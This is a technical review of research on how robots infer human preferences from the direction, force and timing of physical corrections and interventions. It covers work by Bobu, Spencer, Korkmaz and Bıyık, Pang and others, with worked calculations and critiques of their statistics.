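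The two methods also differ in how they update the weights. The older one takes a step of fixed proportion from its current weights, while the directional one keeps track of every set of weights that remains possible and guesses near the middle. Some of the gain may come from this difference rather than from ignoring size. Separating the two effects would require running the older update with every correction set to the same size, which Jin and colleagues did not do in the user study. Successful quadrotor rounds under the older method took 12.20 corrections on average, so some failed rounds might have succeeded if the limit had been higher than 15.

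There is some evidence from corrections of a robot by real users that size can be left out. Wang and Fitzgerald train a neural network to give the corrected motion a higher value than the motion it replaced, and model the probability of that preference as

F((value of corrected − value of planned) / sigma)

where F is the normal distribution function and sigma is the noise in people's preferences. They make this comparison for whole trajectories and also at 30 matching points along the two motions. Comparisons of this kind were particularly good for inferring what goal the person had in mind. They require the correction to be better than the plan but not to be the best possible motion, so a clumsy correction can still be useful.

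Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use directional corrections to learn a safety limit, such as how a robot arm should move while pouring water. Their robots needed a few tens of corrections. They also prove an upper bound on the number of corrections needed for successful learning, and their method can detect when it is unable to represent the limit the person has in mind.

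### Pushes the robot cannot explain

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who pushes a robot arm away from their body and, in doing so, also moves it closer to the table. If the robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people, it wrongly learns to stay low. Updating only the feature that changed most would not help, because the robot lacks the only feature the person cared about. A robot that noticed this mismatch from a single push could save the person many corrections.

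In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a longer version of the work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate its "situational confidence", meaning how well the features it knows about can explain what the person did. They estimate this with the rationality coefficient, beta. A low beta usually means that the person acts unreliably, but here it may equally mean that the person acts sensibly for a reason the robot cannot represent.

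The robot would ideally estimate beta and theta together, but that takes too long during a push. Bobu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the person first decides how the features should change and then chooses a push that will do it. All the pushes that produce the same change in features are equally good apart from the effort, so theta drops out:

P(u given the change in features) ∝ exp(−beta × lambda × |u|²)

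The robot then works out u*, the push that would have produced the same change with the least effort. After an approximation to the total over all possible pushes, the probability of the actual push depends on beta as

beta^(k/2) × exp(−beta × lambda × (|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. This is greatest at

beta-hat = k / (2 × lambda × (|u|² − |u*|²))

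Suppose that k is 2, lambda is 0.05 and the person pushes with 10 newtons. If the smallest push that would have lowered the mug as much is 9.5 newtons, beta-hat is 2 / (0.1 × 9.75), or 2.05. If it is 4 newtons, beta-hat is 2 / (0.1 × 84), or 0.24. In the simplest case, only the downward part of the push lowers the mug, so the first push was about 18 degrees off vertical and the second about 66 degrees. Someone who only wanted to lower the mug would have wasted most of their effort with the second push, so the person probably wanted something else.

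The estimate also depends on force, in a way that is hard to defend. If the first person pushes twice as hard in the same direction, both 10 and 9.5 double, and beta-hat, the robot's confidence in the push, falls to 0.51, a quarter of its earlier value. A feeble push of 1 newton at 66 degrees gets a beta-hat of 23.8, more than ten times that of the well-aimed push of 10 newtons. The formula has this effect because it measures wasted effort in absolute terms. The ratio of |u*| to |u| would measure aim alone, and it stays at 0.95 when the force doubles. Unlike this formula, which lowers confidence as force increases, Hu and colleagues' television recommender raised confidence as viewing increased.

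The robot doesn't use beta-hat directly. Bobu and colleagues first collect pushes whose purpose they know, and record which values of beta-hat occur when the robot has the relevant feature and which occur when it doesn't. Since they use the same lambda throughout, its exact value makes no difference. They do this separately for each feature, because people often disturb several at once. During a task, the robot uses these records to work out p, the probability that a push was about something it knows, and scales its usual update by that:

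theta' = theta + alpha × p × (Phi(xi_H) − Phi(xi_R))

When p is 1, this is the ordinary update, and when p is 0 the robot learns nothing.

Force also has an opposing effect on p. Bobu and colleagues model the feature changes from unexplained pushes as random noise around zero. A hard push that changes a feature a lot is unlikely to be such noise, which raises p even as the push's lower beta-hat reduces it. The larger effect depends on how widely the designer expects the noise to spread. A harder push also still produces a larger feature change, which is multiplied by p, so this method discounts the size of a push but does not ignore it.

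### Testing situational confidence

In a first experiment, 12 people each deliberately corrected a robot arm, changing its distance from the table, its distance from a person or the angle of a cup. Bobu and colleagues calculated what beta-hat would have been if the robot's model had included various subsets of these features. Beta-hat was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). When the model left that feature out, the pushes still changed the features it did include enough to mislead an ordinary learner.

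Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it learned. It carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature that they had to correct. In those tasks, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the right feature values than one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood them any better or completed the task better. That makes sense, because avoiding unintended learning doesn't give the robot the feature it needs to learn what the person meant.

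This is decent evidence that a robot should check the direction of a push before learning from it. But the experimenters told people what to correct, so the pushes were deliberate. A startled person may shove hard in a poor direction, and the robot would then tend to ignore what might be a very strong objection. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. They also found that a missing feature can go unnoticed when it is correlated with a known one. Some people showing the arm how to keep a cup away from their body also kept it away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

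### When a larger correction means something different

All the methods so far assume that a large correction means either the same thing as a small one in the same direction, or the same thing more strongly. Lander (2021), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Force control*, a master's-level project at Delft, proposes that it may mean something different.

 

An arm under impedance control sags under a heavy load. Suppose the planned height is 30 centimetres and the arm hangs at 24. If someone lifts it to 28, they have moved it towards the plan without going past it, so the plan is probably right and the arm is too slack. Lander's robot responds by becoming stiffer. If they lift it to 33, beyond the plan, the robot raises the plan and also becomes stiffer. If they push it down to 20, away from the plan, the robot lowers the plan and leaves its stiffness alone. The boundaries come from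 a ratio:

(corrected height − planned height) / (uncorrected height − planned height)

This is 0.33 for the first correction, −0.5 for the second and 1.67 for the third. Values between 0 and 1 mean "towards", negative values mean "beyond", and values above 1 mean "away".

Lifting the arm by 9 centimetres instead of 4 therefore changes both what the robot infers is wrong and how much it adjusts. The ranges describe where the person moved the arm, not how hard they pushed, and none of them represents stronger disapproval. Lander tested the rules only in simulation, with programmed corrections, so we don't yet know whether people's corrections fall into the three ranges for the reasons the rules assume.

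### Size of change and strength of disapproval

How far a person wants the robot to move is different from how strongly they disapprove. Suppose again that the strength of disapproval is w × D², where D is how far the mug is from the height the person wants. An easygoing person with a w of 0.005 wants the mug 20 centimetres lower, so their strength of disapproval is 2. Another person, with a w of 2.5, wants it only 2 centimetres lower because it is about to clip a laptop, and their strength of disapproval is 10. The second person disapproves five times as strongly, although they want the mug moved only a tenth as far.

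If both people push the mug exactly as far as they want it to go, a robot that learns in proportion to the displacement changes its weight on height ten times as much for the easygoing person. It measures both distances correctly but wrongly infers that the easygoing person cares more about height. A robot that learns only from the direction of a push avoids this error because it treats the two pushes alike, but it gets no early sign that the other person minds more.

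Further corrections could supply that information, but people stop correcting once the motion is good enough. In Jin and colleagues' quadrotor game, the features include each coordinate of the drone's position and its square. The two weights for a coordinate together influence where the reward is highest, and the weight on the square determines how steeply the reward falls as the drone moves away from there. When the participant succeeded in the round mentioned earlier, the weights on the squares of the two horizontal coordinates were still at their starting value of 0.50, while those on the coordinates themselves had moved by 3.11 and 4.89. The robot had learned where to fly without learning much about how bad it would be to fly elsewhere. In the pendulum simulation, too, the motion became correct after about 10 corrections, but the weights took about 20.

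So the size of a push may be a poor guide to how far the robot should change its weights, but still be evidence of which faults matter most to the person. Smith and Peters found that people squeeze harder when one option is worth much more to them, which gives some reason to expect this. A robot could take the new position from where the person leaves the arm, and use force only as weak evidence about which fault to fix when it can't fix both. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Bobu and colleagues tested anything like this. A suitable experiment would keep the required movement the same and vary how much the outcome matters to the person.

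Priority may also be measurable without force. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let a person rearrange the scene while a virtual robot repeats the same motion. If someone slides a laptop out from under the robot's path, the path stays the same, so only the laptop can explain the edit. In one test, the laptop stood next to a cup that didn't matter. None of the models learned from corrections to the robot's path that the laptop was the problem, but one came close when it learned from edits that moved the laptop.

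Ngui and colleagues suggest that when a person stops correcting or editing at the boundary of what they find acceptable, the stopping point could also show how much a preference matters to them, as it can when someone pushes a robot arm. They have not yet recovered weights this way, and they generated the edits in their experiments themselves, so it is still unknown whether other people would stop at that boundary.

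## What the moment of stepping in says

The moment when someone first steps in to correct a robot may mark one edge of what they find acceptable, just as the place where they stop correcting it marks another. A person who pushes the mug down once it has risen to 60 centimetres has already let it pass 50 and 55. Timing is also easier to record than force because it requires no force sensor, so the same methods work for model cars and for arms that people steer with a game controller.

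### Good enough until someone steps in

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a supervisor divides everything a robot might do into a "good enough" region and the rest. The supervisor leaves the robot alone while it stays in the good enough region, even if they would have acted differently themselves. As soon as it leaves, they take over and bring it back. The supervisor therefore found the robot's behavior tolerable until the moment they intervened.

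The robot learns a score for each action in each situation, with higher scores for better actions. Whatever it did while the supervisor left it alone should score at least B, and whatever it did just before an intervention should score less than B. The supervisor's own actions should also score higher than the alternatives to them. For the first two rules, the training penalties are

max(0, B − score) for a tolerated moment

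max(0, score − B) for a bad one

The value of B makes no difference, because adding 10 to B and to every score leaves the penalties unchanged. Spencer and colleagues set B to zero. A bad moment then incurs no penalty whether it scores −0.1 or −10. The robot learns where the boundary lies, but it can't learn from an intervention how far past the boundary it had gone.

The supervisor also doesn't say when the behaviour became bad. Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale model car that plans its route 15 steps (about 3 metres) ahead. They labelled the last 15 steps before each intervention as bad, reasoning that the car has usually been heading for a bad spot for that long before reaching it. The first of those steps gets the same label as the last, although the supervisor may have seen nothing wrong at that point.

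Even these coarse labels helped the car steer more smoothly. On a sharp right turn, a car that learned only from the supervisor's own driving avoided collisions after 560 samples, while a car that also learned from when the supervisor did and did not step in needed 1,120. But the first car had mostly seen emergency recoveries, so it weaved. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for the second car and 0.0114 for the supervisor.

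That supervisor had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible. In a longer version of the work, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a simulated supervisor in a driving game often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. The learner improved quickly at first, then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human supervisor might have a similar effect.

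They also varied how strict a simulated supervisor was by changing its intervention threshold, which is how far the car's driving could fall short before the supervisor stepped in. A very strict supervisor took over so often that the car rarely made the mistakes it could have learned from, and a very lenient one gave it hardly anything to learn from. Both supervisors used the same weights to judge the driving, so they stepped in at different moments only because they tolerated different amounts of bad driving.

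### A probability of stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the sharp boundary with a probability. They ask whether you would stop a robot that was moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop, and then whether you would do so if the jar were plastic. The answer depends on what you expect the robot to do, and on how bad the result would be. Their formula contains both:

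P(intervene) = F((value the person wants − value expected from the robot − c) / sigma)

F is again the normal distribution function. The value of an action is the total reward the person expects from that action onwards. The first value is for the action the person would take. The second is an average over the actions they think the robot might take, because they must decide before seeing what it does. The difference between the two is the shortfall, c is the intervention threshold, and sigma is the noise in the decision. When the shortfall equals c, the person steps in with probability 0.5.

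This shortfall is close to strength of disapproval defined as a difference in reward, so the formula seems to offer a way to measure it. Every step at which the person does nothing also counts as evidence, since the formula also gives the probability of doing nothing.

Korkmaz and Bıyık, however, avoid learning the reward function by assuming that people choose actions according to the noisily rational model with beta set to 1. Under that model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. If a person is 7.4 times as likely to steer left as right, left is worth 2 more. The robot can therefore train one neural network to imitate the person and another to predict what the person expects from the robot, and calculate the shortfall from the probabilities. But someone who always steers left out of habit will seem to care a great deal about going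 left, which is the scale problem again.

The sizes of c and sigma have no fixed meaning either. Korkmaz and Bıyık set them by hand for each task, because the logarithms vary in scale between controllers. The values make the learning work, but they don't measure anyone's tolerance. Across five tasks, c ranged from 3 to 150 and sigma from 1 to 200. In simulation, they adjusted c so that interventions happened less than 30% of the time. For their real robot, c was 70 and sigma 100, which gives a person a 24% chance of stepping in at any step even when they expect the robot to do exactly as well as they would.

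In one study, 10 people watched a robot arm try to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and could take over with a game controller whenever they liked. They did so about 30–40% of the time. The formula predicted their interventions better than always guessing "no intervention", and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds to classify interventions. That is decent support for the formula as a predictor, but the study did not measure how much each participant minded the robot's mistakes, so it can't show whether the shortfalls inside the formula were the right size.

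*RLIF* (2023) simulates supervisors with a simpler rule. If the robot's action is worse than the supervisor's by more than a fixed amount, the supervisor steps in with a fixed probability, such as 0.95. Under this rule, a supervisor can correctly see that the robot is failing without being able to do much better. The learner treats every intervention as the same penalty, however much worse the robot's action was. *RLIF* acknowledges that the rule may not represent real people well.

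### Fast decline or low tolerance

Suppose the mug is drifting upwards, the shortfall in the watcher's eyes grows by 0.1 a second, and there is no noise. A person with a c of 0.5 steps in after 5 seconds and a person with a c of 0.8 after 8. In general,

time of intervention = c / rate at which the shortfall grows

An early intervention can mean that the shortfall was growing quickly or that the person tolerates little. If the robot sees someone intervene at 5 seconds, the shortfall may have been growing at 0.1 a second and the person's c may be 0.5, or it may have been growing at 0.16 a second and their c may be 0.8.

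In this model, a person also steps in at the same shortfall, c, every time, so they disapprove no more strongly when they step in early than when they step in late. If the robot does something sudden, such as dropping the mug, the shortfall may jump well past c, and we can infer from the timing only that it was at least c. The two people at the table in the first section, whose strengths of disapproval were 1 and 2, would be easy to tell apart if both had a c of 1.5, because only the second would ever step in. If the second person's c were 3, neither would step in.

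Comparing interventions by the same person is more useful. Suppose the robot's chance of hitting the jar grows by 5 percentage points a second. If breaking a glass jar would be a loss of 10 to the person and knocking over a plastic one a loss of 2, the shortfall grows by 0.5 a second for glass and 0.1 for plastic. With a c of 0.5, the person steps in after 1 second for glass and 5 seconds for plastic. The inverse ratio of the two times gives the ratio of the two losses, and the robot can calculate this without c.

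The robot can compare features in the same way. If someone steps in once the mug is 10 centimetres too high or tilted by 15 degrees, those two faults are equally bad to them, so a centimetre of height matters 1.5 times as much as a degree of tilt.

These comparisons only work if c stays the same, and Korkmaz and Bıyık describe c as depending on how much effort it takes to intervene. Someone already holding the controller will step in earlier than if they first had to put down a drink and pick up the controller. A robot that ignored this would infer from the later intervention that the mug bothered them less.

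Noise also makes the predicted time depend on how often the robot applies the formula, because the formula gives a separate probability at every step. For example, when c is 0.5, sigma is 0.1 and the shortfall grows by 0.1 a second, applying the formula once a second with fresh noise each time predicts that the person will probably have stepped in by 5 seconds. Applying it ten times a second moves that prediction to about 3.9 seconds, although nothing about the person has changed. A designer would have to refit c and sigma after changing how often the robot applies the formula, which is another reason not to treat them as facts about the person.

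### What prompts people to step in

The largest body of evidence on the timing of corrections comes from a Yale University paper, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026). It analyses 7,435 episodes in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. The episodes contained 3,585 corrections. The experimenters made some of the robot's targets slightly off or completely wrong, and varied how clearly its motion showed where it was going. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that each success would raise their bonus, but the robot was following planned paths and everyone got the full bonus.

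Wang and colleagues described the robot's motion at each moment with seven features:

- how well its direction matched the smooth motion a person might expect
- how far it was from where that motion would have put it
- how directly it was heading for the goal
- how steady its direction was
- how clearly its motion revealed the goal
- how far it still had to go
- how efficient its path was, which they call optimality

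They trained a neural network on these features to predict whether and when a person would make their first correction. They compared it with the same network using optimality alone, because earlier models of corrections commonly rely on it. Over 200 random splits of the data, the seven-feature network better predicted whether a correction had happened yet, especially when the data included late corrections. It also came closer to the true number of corrections. Its estimates of their timing were more accurate, except when the data included only corrections from the first 70% of the path.

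No single feature accounted for the advantage. Leaving out optimality made the predictions worse in most comparisons, and leaving out how directly the robot was heading for the goal made them worse at some stages. Leaving out the remaining distance to the goal improved them in most comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that people attend more to whether the robot moves as they expect than to how far it is from the goal.

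The comparison shows that a learner that attributes every early intervention to an inefficient path will often get the reason wrong, and so will misjudge how strongly the person disapproves. It doesn't show that people depart from the noisily rational model, because "optimality" here depended only on path length. A person could follow a reward function perfectly and still step in over a strange change of direction, if the function penalized such changes.

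Most people also waited a long time. Only 876 of the corrections, about a quarter, came within the first 90% of the robot's planned path. A threshold learner would label most of the remaining paths as good enough, including those of robots heading for the wrong hole from the start. Perhaps the participants could not yet see the mistake, or they saw it and thought it would be easier to fix at the end. Korkmaz and Bıyık mention the second possibility as a limitation of their formula, since people may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way.

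### Using timing to infer the goal

Wang and colleagues also tested whether timing helps a robot work out what the person wants. For each possible goal, the trained network estimates how likely a person with that goal would have been to step in at that moment. Suppose the robot's path has looked fine for the red hole throughout, but has just begun to turn away from the blue one. A correction at that moment makes blue more likely. The robot then combines this with where the person grabbed it and which way they began to pull:

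P(goal) ∝ P(timing given goal)^0.8 × P(grab and pull given goal)^0.2

Wang and colleagues chose the exponents by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best estimates on some of the data.

At the start of a correction, timing and position together gave a better estimate of the goal than either alone, as long as corrections in the last tenth of the path were left out. With those corrections included, the combined estimate was worse than the one from position alone. People that late in the path usually grabbed the arm close to the goal, so its position was already a good estimate. Timing also didn't improve the estimate after people let go, because they nearly always did so very close to the right hole.

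This result is useful for designing a robot that starts helping before the person has finished pushing. It concerns which hole the person wants, though, not how much they mind the wrong one. Each hole was worth the same bonus, so everybody had the same reason to care about each one.

### Ranking the moments before an intervention

Wang and Fitzgerald, who used corrected motions as preferences, also looked at the seconds before each of the 876 corrections. They tried two hypotheses about how the person rated the robot during that time, since the learner has no direct information about this.

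Under the first assumption, the robot's behaviour seems to get a little worse from one moment to the next until the person steps in. If someone intervenes at step 50, step 10 was better than step 11, step 11 better than step 12, and so on. Under the second, the robot seems to improve up to a peak and then get worse. Nobody records when the peak was, so the learner estimates one for each episode, fits a value function to the resulting preferences, uses it to improve the estimates, and repeats until the peaks stop changing.

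They judged the resulting value functions on two tasks. One was to infer the goal, scored by a measure of mismatch called KL divergence, where zero is perfect. The other was to forecast how many seconds remained until the person would step in. While choosing the settings, they obtained these averages:

| Source of the preferences | Mismatch in inferred goal | Error in forecast (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
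| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Peak, then drop, before the intervention | 0.239 | 1.11 |
| Corrected against planned motion, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Corrected against planned motion, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 |

The steady decline gave the best forecasts. In the final tests, a system that kept both the value function from the steady decline and the one from point-by-point comparisons did about as well on each task as the better of the two. It also beat, on both tasks, a version of MILE that Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted to learn values.

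Shuffling the order of the values before each intervention made the forecasts worse for five of the six systems compared. The exception was the system that learned only from point-by-point comparisons after the intervention. So the forecasts depend on how the values change over time as well as on how high or low they are.

The experiment gives only weak support for the idea that people's opinion of the robot declines steadily until they intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald specified in training that the values fell, and the learner found a function of the motion that did so. Many things change steadily as a robot moves along its path, including its distance from the goal, so the function may partly be measuring elapsed time. The researchers trained and tested it only on episodes that ended in a correction. One check would be whether the values also fall when nobody steps in.

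In their preferences, each pair of neighbouring moments also gets the same label, "the earlier one was better", whether the robot was getting slightly or much worse. The learner has to estimate how much worse it got from the features, with a noise level that Wang and Fitzgerald fixed at 0.1. So a steep fall in the learned value before an intervention isn't direct evidence of strong disapproval.

The forecasts were about as accurate for people outside the training data as for people in it. That is encouraging for a robot that meets new users, but it doesn't mean that everyone has the same threshold. The system's input didn't identify who made each correction, so it couldn't adjust to individual tolerance even for people in the training data. Some of the remaining error may come from differences in tolerance.

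### Stepping in when progress stalls

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that people react to how good or bad the robot's behaviour is at a given moment. They had eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. To judge each step, they trained a separate value function that estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task.

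People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen for a while, and this held for every participant and every task. They do not seem to have been reacting to single bad actions, because the robot's actions, compared with the best available, were almost equally good whether or not people stepped in.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule that looks back over the last k steps:

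progress = value now − value k steps ago

The rule has the simulated person step in with one probability if progress is below a threshold and with another if it isn't. On data not used for fitting, 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real, and it predicted 60.6% of all real interventions. For a rule based on how bad the current action was, the figures were 11.4% and 44.9%. For random guesses at the true rate of intervention, both were 8.4%. Progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted were false alarms, so it leaves out a lot of what makes people step in.

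The rule did better at the less demanding task of ranking learning methods. Six methods ranked in the same order of success with the simulated person as with four real people. This result is useful to researchers who want to compare methods without recruiting people, but they can learn little from it about any individual intervention.

Two details of the study may have favoured progress. The value function measured only how soon the robot would succeed, so it did not reflect clumsy or alarming motions that still led to success. And Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making "insufficient progress". If the participants were instructed to do this, it is less surprising that they did. Still, an older system relied on a similar pattern. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports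 that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble getting into a narrow stage of the task, and hand back control once it is through.

The participants often controlled the robot poorly. Their actions left it needing 3.16 times as many steps to finish as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations by people. In 30.1% of the stretches under their control, the robot ended up further from success. Depending on the participant, their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These results fit poorly with MILE's assumption that people step in because they would do considerably better, although the participants may have thought they would. A learner also can't estimate how strongly a person disapproves by subtracting the value of the robot's action from the value of the person's next action, because the person may have wanted something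 much better than they managed to do.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their robot gets the same small bonus for each step under human control, with no estimate of how strongly the person disapproved. They keep the bonus from spreading to the steps before the intervention, because otherwise the robot would learn to value the failures that made people step in. The method reached success rates 10–50% higher than rival methods, with almost 30% less human effort on real robots.

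### Dislike and lost confidence

If people step in when progress stalls, a learner that assumes they step in when an error gets too large can rank two errors in the wrong order. For example, a person might let the mug continue while it is 20 centimetres too high but coming down steadily, then push it down a minute later after it has hovered 5 centimetres too high for several seconds. The learner would infer that the person accepts an error of 20 centimetres but not one of 5.

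But stepping in when progress stalls can still be consistent with the formula in MILE. The formula compares what the person wants with what they expect from the robot, and that expectation can change even if the robot stays in the same position. Suppose a person has a c of 0.5, values a finished task at 1, and is sure they could finish it themselves. At first they think the robot has an 80% chance of finishing, so the shortfall is 0.2. After three failed grasps they put the chance at 40%. The shortfall is now 0.6, which is more than c, and they take over, even though the third grasp was no worse than the first.

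Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest an extension along these lines, in which the person's beliefs about the robot change as they watch it. Teegavarapu and colleagues compare their finding to models of how parents decide when to help a child, which include the child's ability over time. Neither group has tested whether lost confidence explains the interventions in their data.

How strongly a person disapproves would still affect when they step in. If finishing the task were worth 2 to them, they would take over once they thought the robot had less than a 75% chance of success, probably after the first failed grasp. But someone who valued the task at 1 and initially gave the robot a 55% chance might take over at the same point. The robot could tell these two people apart only if it knew what each had expected, which depends on what they had seen it do before. Comparing interventions that followed similar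 histories, such as those after a first failure, would be safer than treating every early intervention as strong disapproval.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), the experiment that supplied the Yale corrections, people tended to step in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, so confidence in a robot doesn't always make people wait.

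## What the force and timing of real corrections depend on

If force and timing show how strongly people disapprove, people should push harder and sooner when a robot makes a worse mistake. Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons (2025), in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, tested this with eight people and a robot arm that made mistakes of varying seriousness. They expected people to correct unsafe behaviour earlier, harder and for longer than slight deviations.

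### Force and the kind of mistake

The arm put a round peg into a hole, poured foam balls from a cup into a basket without hitting an obstacle, and drew a square on a whiteboard before erasing it. Pang and colleagues programmed every run in advance to be one of four kinds:

- no error, in which the arm did the task directly
- substandard, in which it succeeded by a needlessly long route
- task failure, such as choosing the wrong hole or pouring too early
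- safety error, such as hitting the basket or moving out towards the participant

Not every task included every kind of error; the drawing task, for example, had no safety errors. Participants practised moving the arm and saw the right motion once before each task. They then watched each run eight times in a shuffled order, for a total of 112 runs per person, and could push the arm or press an emergency stop.

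The type of run greatly affected how hard people pushed, but had little effect on how long they spent correcting. The table gives F statistics, which compare the variation between types of run with the variation within them. A value near 1 means no detectable difference.

| Task | Force | Time spent correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Peg | 347.8 | 2.96 (p = 0.020) |
| Pouring | 185.1 | 0.60 (p = 0.67) |
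| Drawing | 51.3 | 2.45 (p = 0.065) |

The p-values for force are tiny, about 10⁻¹⁰⁶ in the peg task. A test can only give a value that small from these data if it counts every run as a separate observation. But the runs came from only eight people, each with their own way of pushing, so the p-values overstate how sure we can be that the result holds for other people.

Participants typically stepped in two to four seconds after a mistake began, and sooner for safety errors than for task failures. Threshold models would predict the earlier response to safety errors if unsafe behaviour gets worse faster. Pang and colleagues also used the delay to teach the robot. Like Spencer and colleagues, they had it treat the motion just before an intervention as an example of what not to do. After one demonstration and four corrections, a robot carrying a cup tilted it nearly 50% less than one trained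 on five demonstrations alone. It also did about 20% better than a robot that learned only from the corrected motion. This method uses the delay to find the bad behaviour, not to measure how bad it was.

People also pushed the arm during faultless runs, which is harder to explain. They started about three seconds in, spent about as long on these runs as on those with mistakes, and sometimes pushed harder than they did for a task failure. Pang and colleagues suggest that participants had stopped trusting the robot and were anticipating errors. That would be understandable, since four out of five runs in the peg and pouring tasks contained an error.

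### Force required by the robot

The arm was under impedance control with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, so holding it 5 centimetres off its path took 15 newtons and holding it 10 centimetres off took 30. Suppose a peg is about to miss its hole by 1 centimetre on one run, and the arm swings 10 centimetres too close to the participant on another. Correcting the swing takes ten times as much force as correcting the peg, even if the participant minds both mistakes equally.

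Pang and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference in force. They argue that it can't explain everything, because people would then have used the least force on faultless runs. But the spring pulls the arm back to its programmed path whether that path is good or bad, so someone who wrongly expects a mistake and moves the arm 5 centimetres off a perfect path also needs 15 newtons. The faultless runs show that force did not depend simply on how badly the robot behaved, but they don't rule out the mechanical explanation. At most, people may have been objecting to what they thought the robot was about to do.

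The difficulty is greater because Pang and colleagues measured force as the average torque at the arm's joints while the arm was off its programmed path. Torque depends on leverage, so a push of 15 newtons produces 9 newton-metres at a joint 60 centimetres away, but only 4.5 at one 30 centimetres away. The same push can look stronger when the arm is stretched out. A collision with the box or basket also loads the joints, so some of the "interaction force" in runs with collisions may have come from the object. Since Pang and colleagues also recorded the arm's position, they could check how much of the difference in force between mistakes remains after accounting for how far people moved the arm.

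Other arms resist far more. In *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026), a person leaned slowly on the tool of an industrial arm with a stiff controller. A push of 20 to 25 newtons moved the tool only 5.4 millimetres. The same push would have moved an arm with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre about 7 or 8 centimetres. The controller could resist with at most 20 newtons, and friction in the joints resisted the rest, so pushing harder didn't move the tool any further. A learner that measured pushes by displacement would not have detected the extra force.

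The same arm can be stiffer in one direction than in another. Pang and colleagues set the stiffness in their cup-carrying experiment to 1,500 newtons per metre along one axis and 100 along the other two, so moving the arm 5 centimetres takes 75 newtons along the first axis and 5 along either of the others.

A robot's motion also affects how hard people push, even when they try to push steadily. In *Dynamic Primitives Limit Human Force Regulation During Motion*, West, Hermus and colleagues (2022) asked 11 people to hold a robot's handle as it travelled round an ellipse 30 centimetres long, and to push it along with a constant 5 newtons. Their typical error was between 3.1 and 3.9 newtons. They stopped improving after the first few trials, even when a screen showed them how hard they were pushing. The errors varied with the handle's position. West and colleagues think that people plan a movement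 and let the springiness of their arm produce the force, so the robot's motion affects that force.

Pushes of 5 and 8 newtons on a moving arm may therefore be attempts to push equally hard. Real corrections are usually shorter than the 12-second pushes in this experiment, and people making them aren't trying to hit a target force, so the error may differ in size. Still, a learner should not infer much from differences of a few newtons.

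### The robot's track record

The timing of a correction depends partly on what the robot did earlier. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised the Yale robot arm through 64 attempts at fitting shapes into holes. The researchers programmed the arm to succeed in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the rest. Each participant also saw one of three kinds of motion. Legible motion exaggerated the direction of travel so that people could tell early where the arm was going, predictable motion was short and direct, and illegible motion headed towards the wrong holes first. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

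People corrected the better robot sooner than the worse one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and give it more time. With legible motion, the average correction came after 13.6 seconds for the better robot, with 16% of its path left, and after 14.8 seconds for the worse one, with 4% left. Predictable motion gave a similar result, at 13.5 and 14.3 seconds.

Both groups expected a bonus for each success, so a shape in the wrong hole should have mattered about equally to them. A learner that treated earlier corrections as stronger disapproval would wrongly infer that people supervising the better robot cared more about the task. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. In MILE's formula, this would mean a lower intervention threshold for the better robot, with no change in how much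 people value success.

The paper also reports that people needlessly corrected 9.8% of the better robot's successful runs and 2.0% of the worse robot's, and that they missed 2.8% of the better robot's failures and 11.3% of the worse robot's. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's counts. Thirty people supervised the worse robot, for a total of 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. At the reported rates, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper gives 1,411.

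The counts fit much better if 11.3% is the share of *uncorrected* runs that were failures and 2.0% is the share of *corrections* that were needless, so the researchers seem to have swapped the labels of their measures. If so, people missed about 4% of the worse robot's failures and 7% of the better robot's, as the researchers had originally predicted, and needlessly corrected about 6% of successful runs for both. A robot that usually fails will leave more failures among its uncorrected runs even if people watch it just as carefully, so designers have reason to doubt the published conclusion that people let an incompetent robot's mistakes pass.

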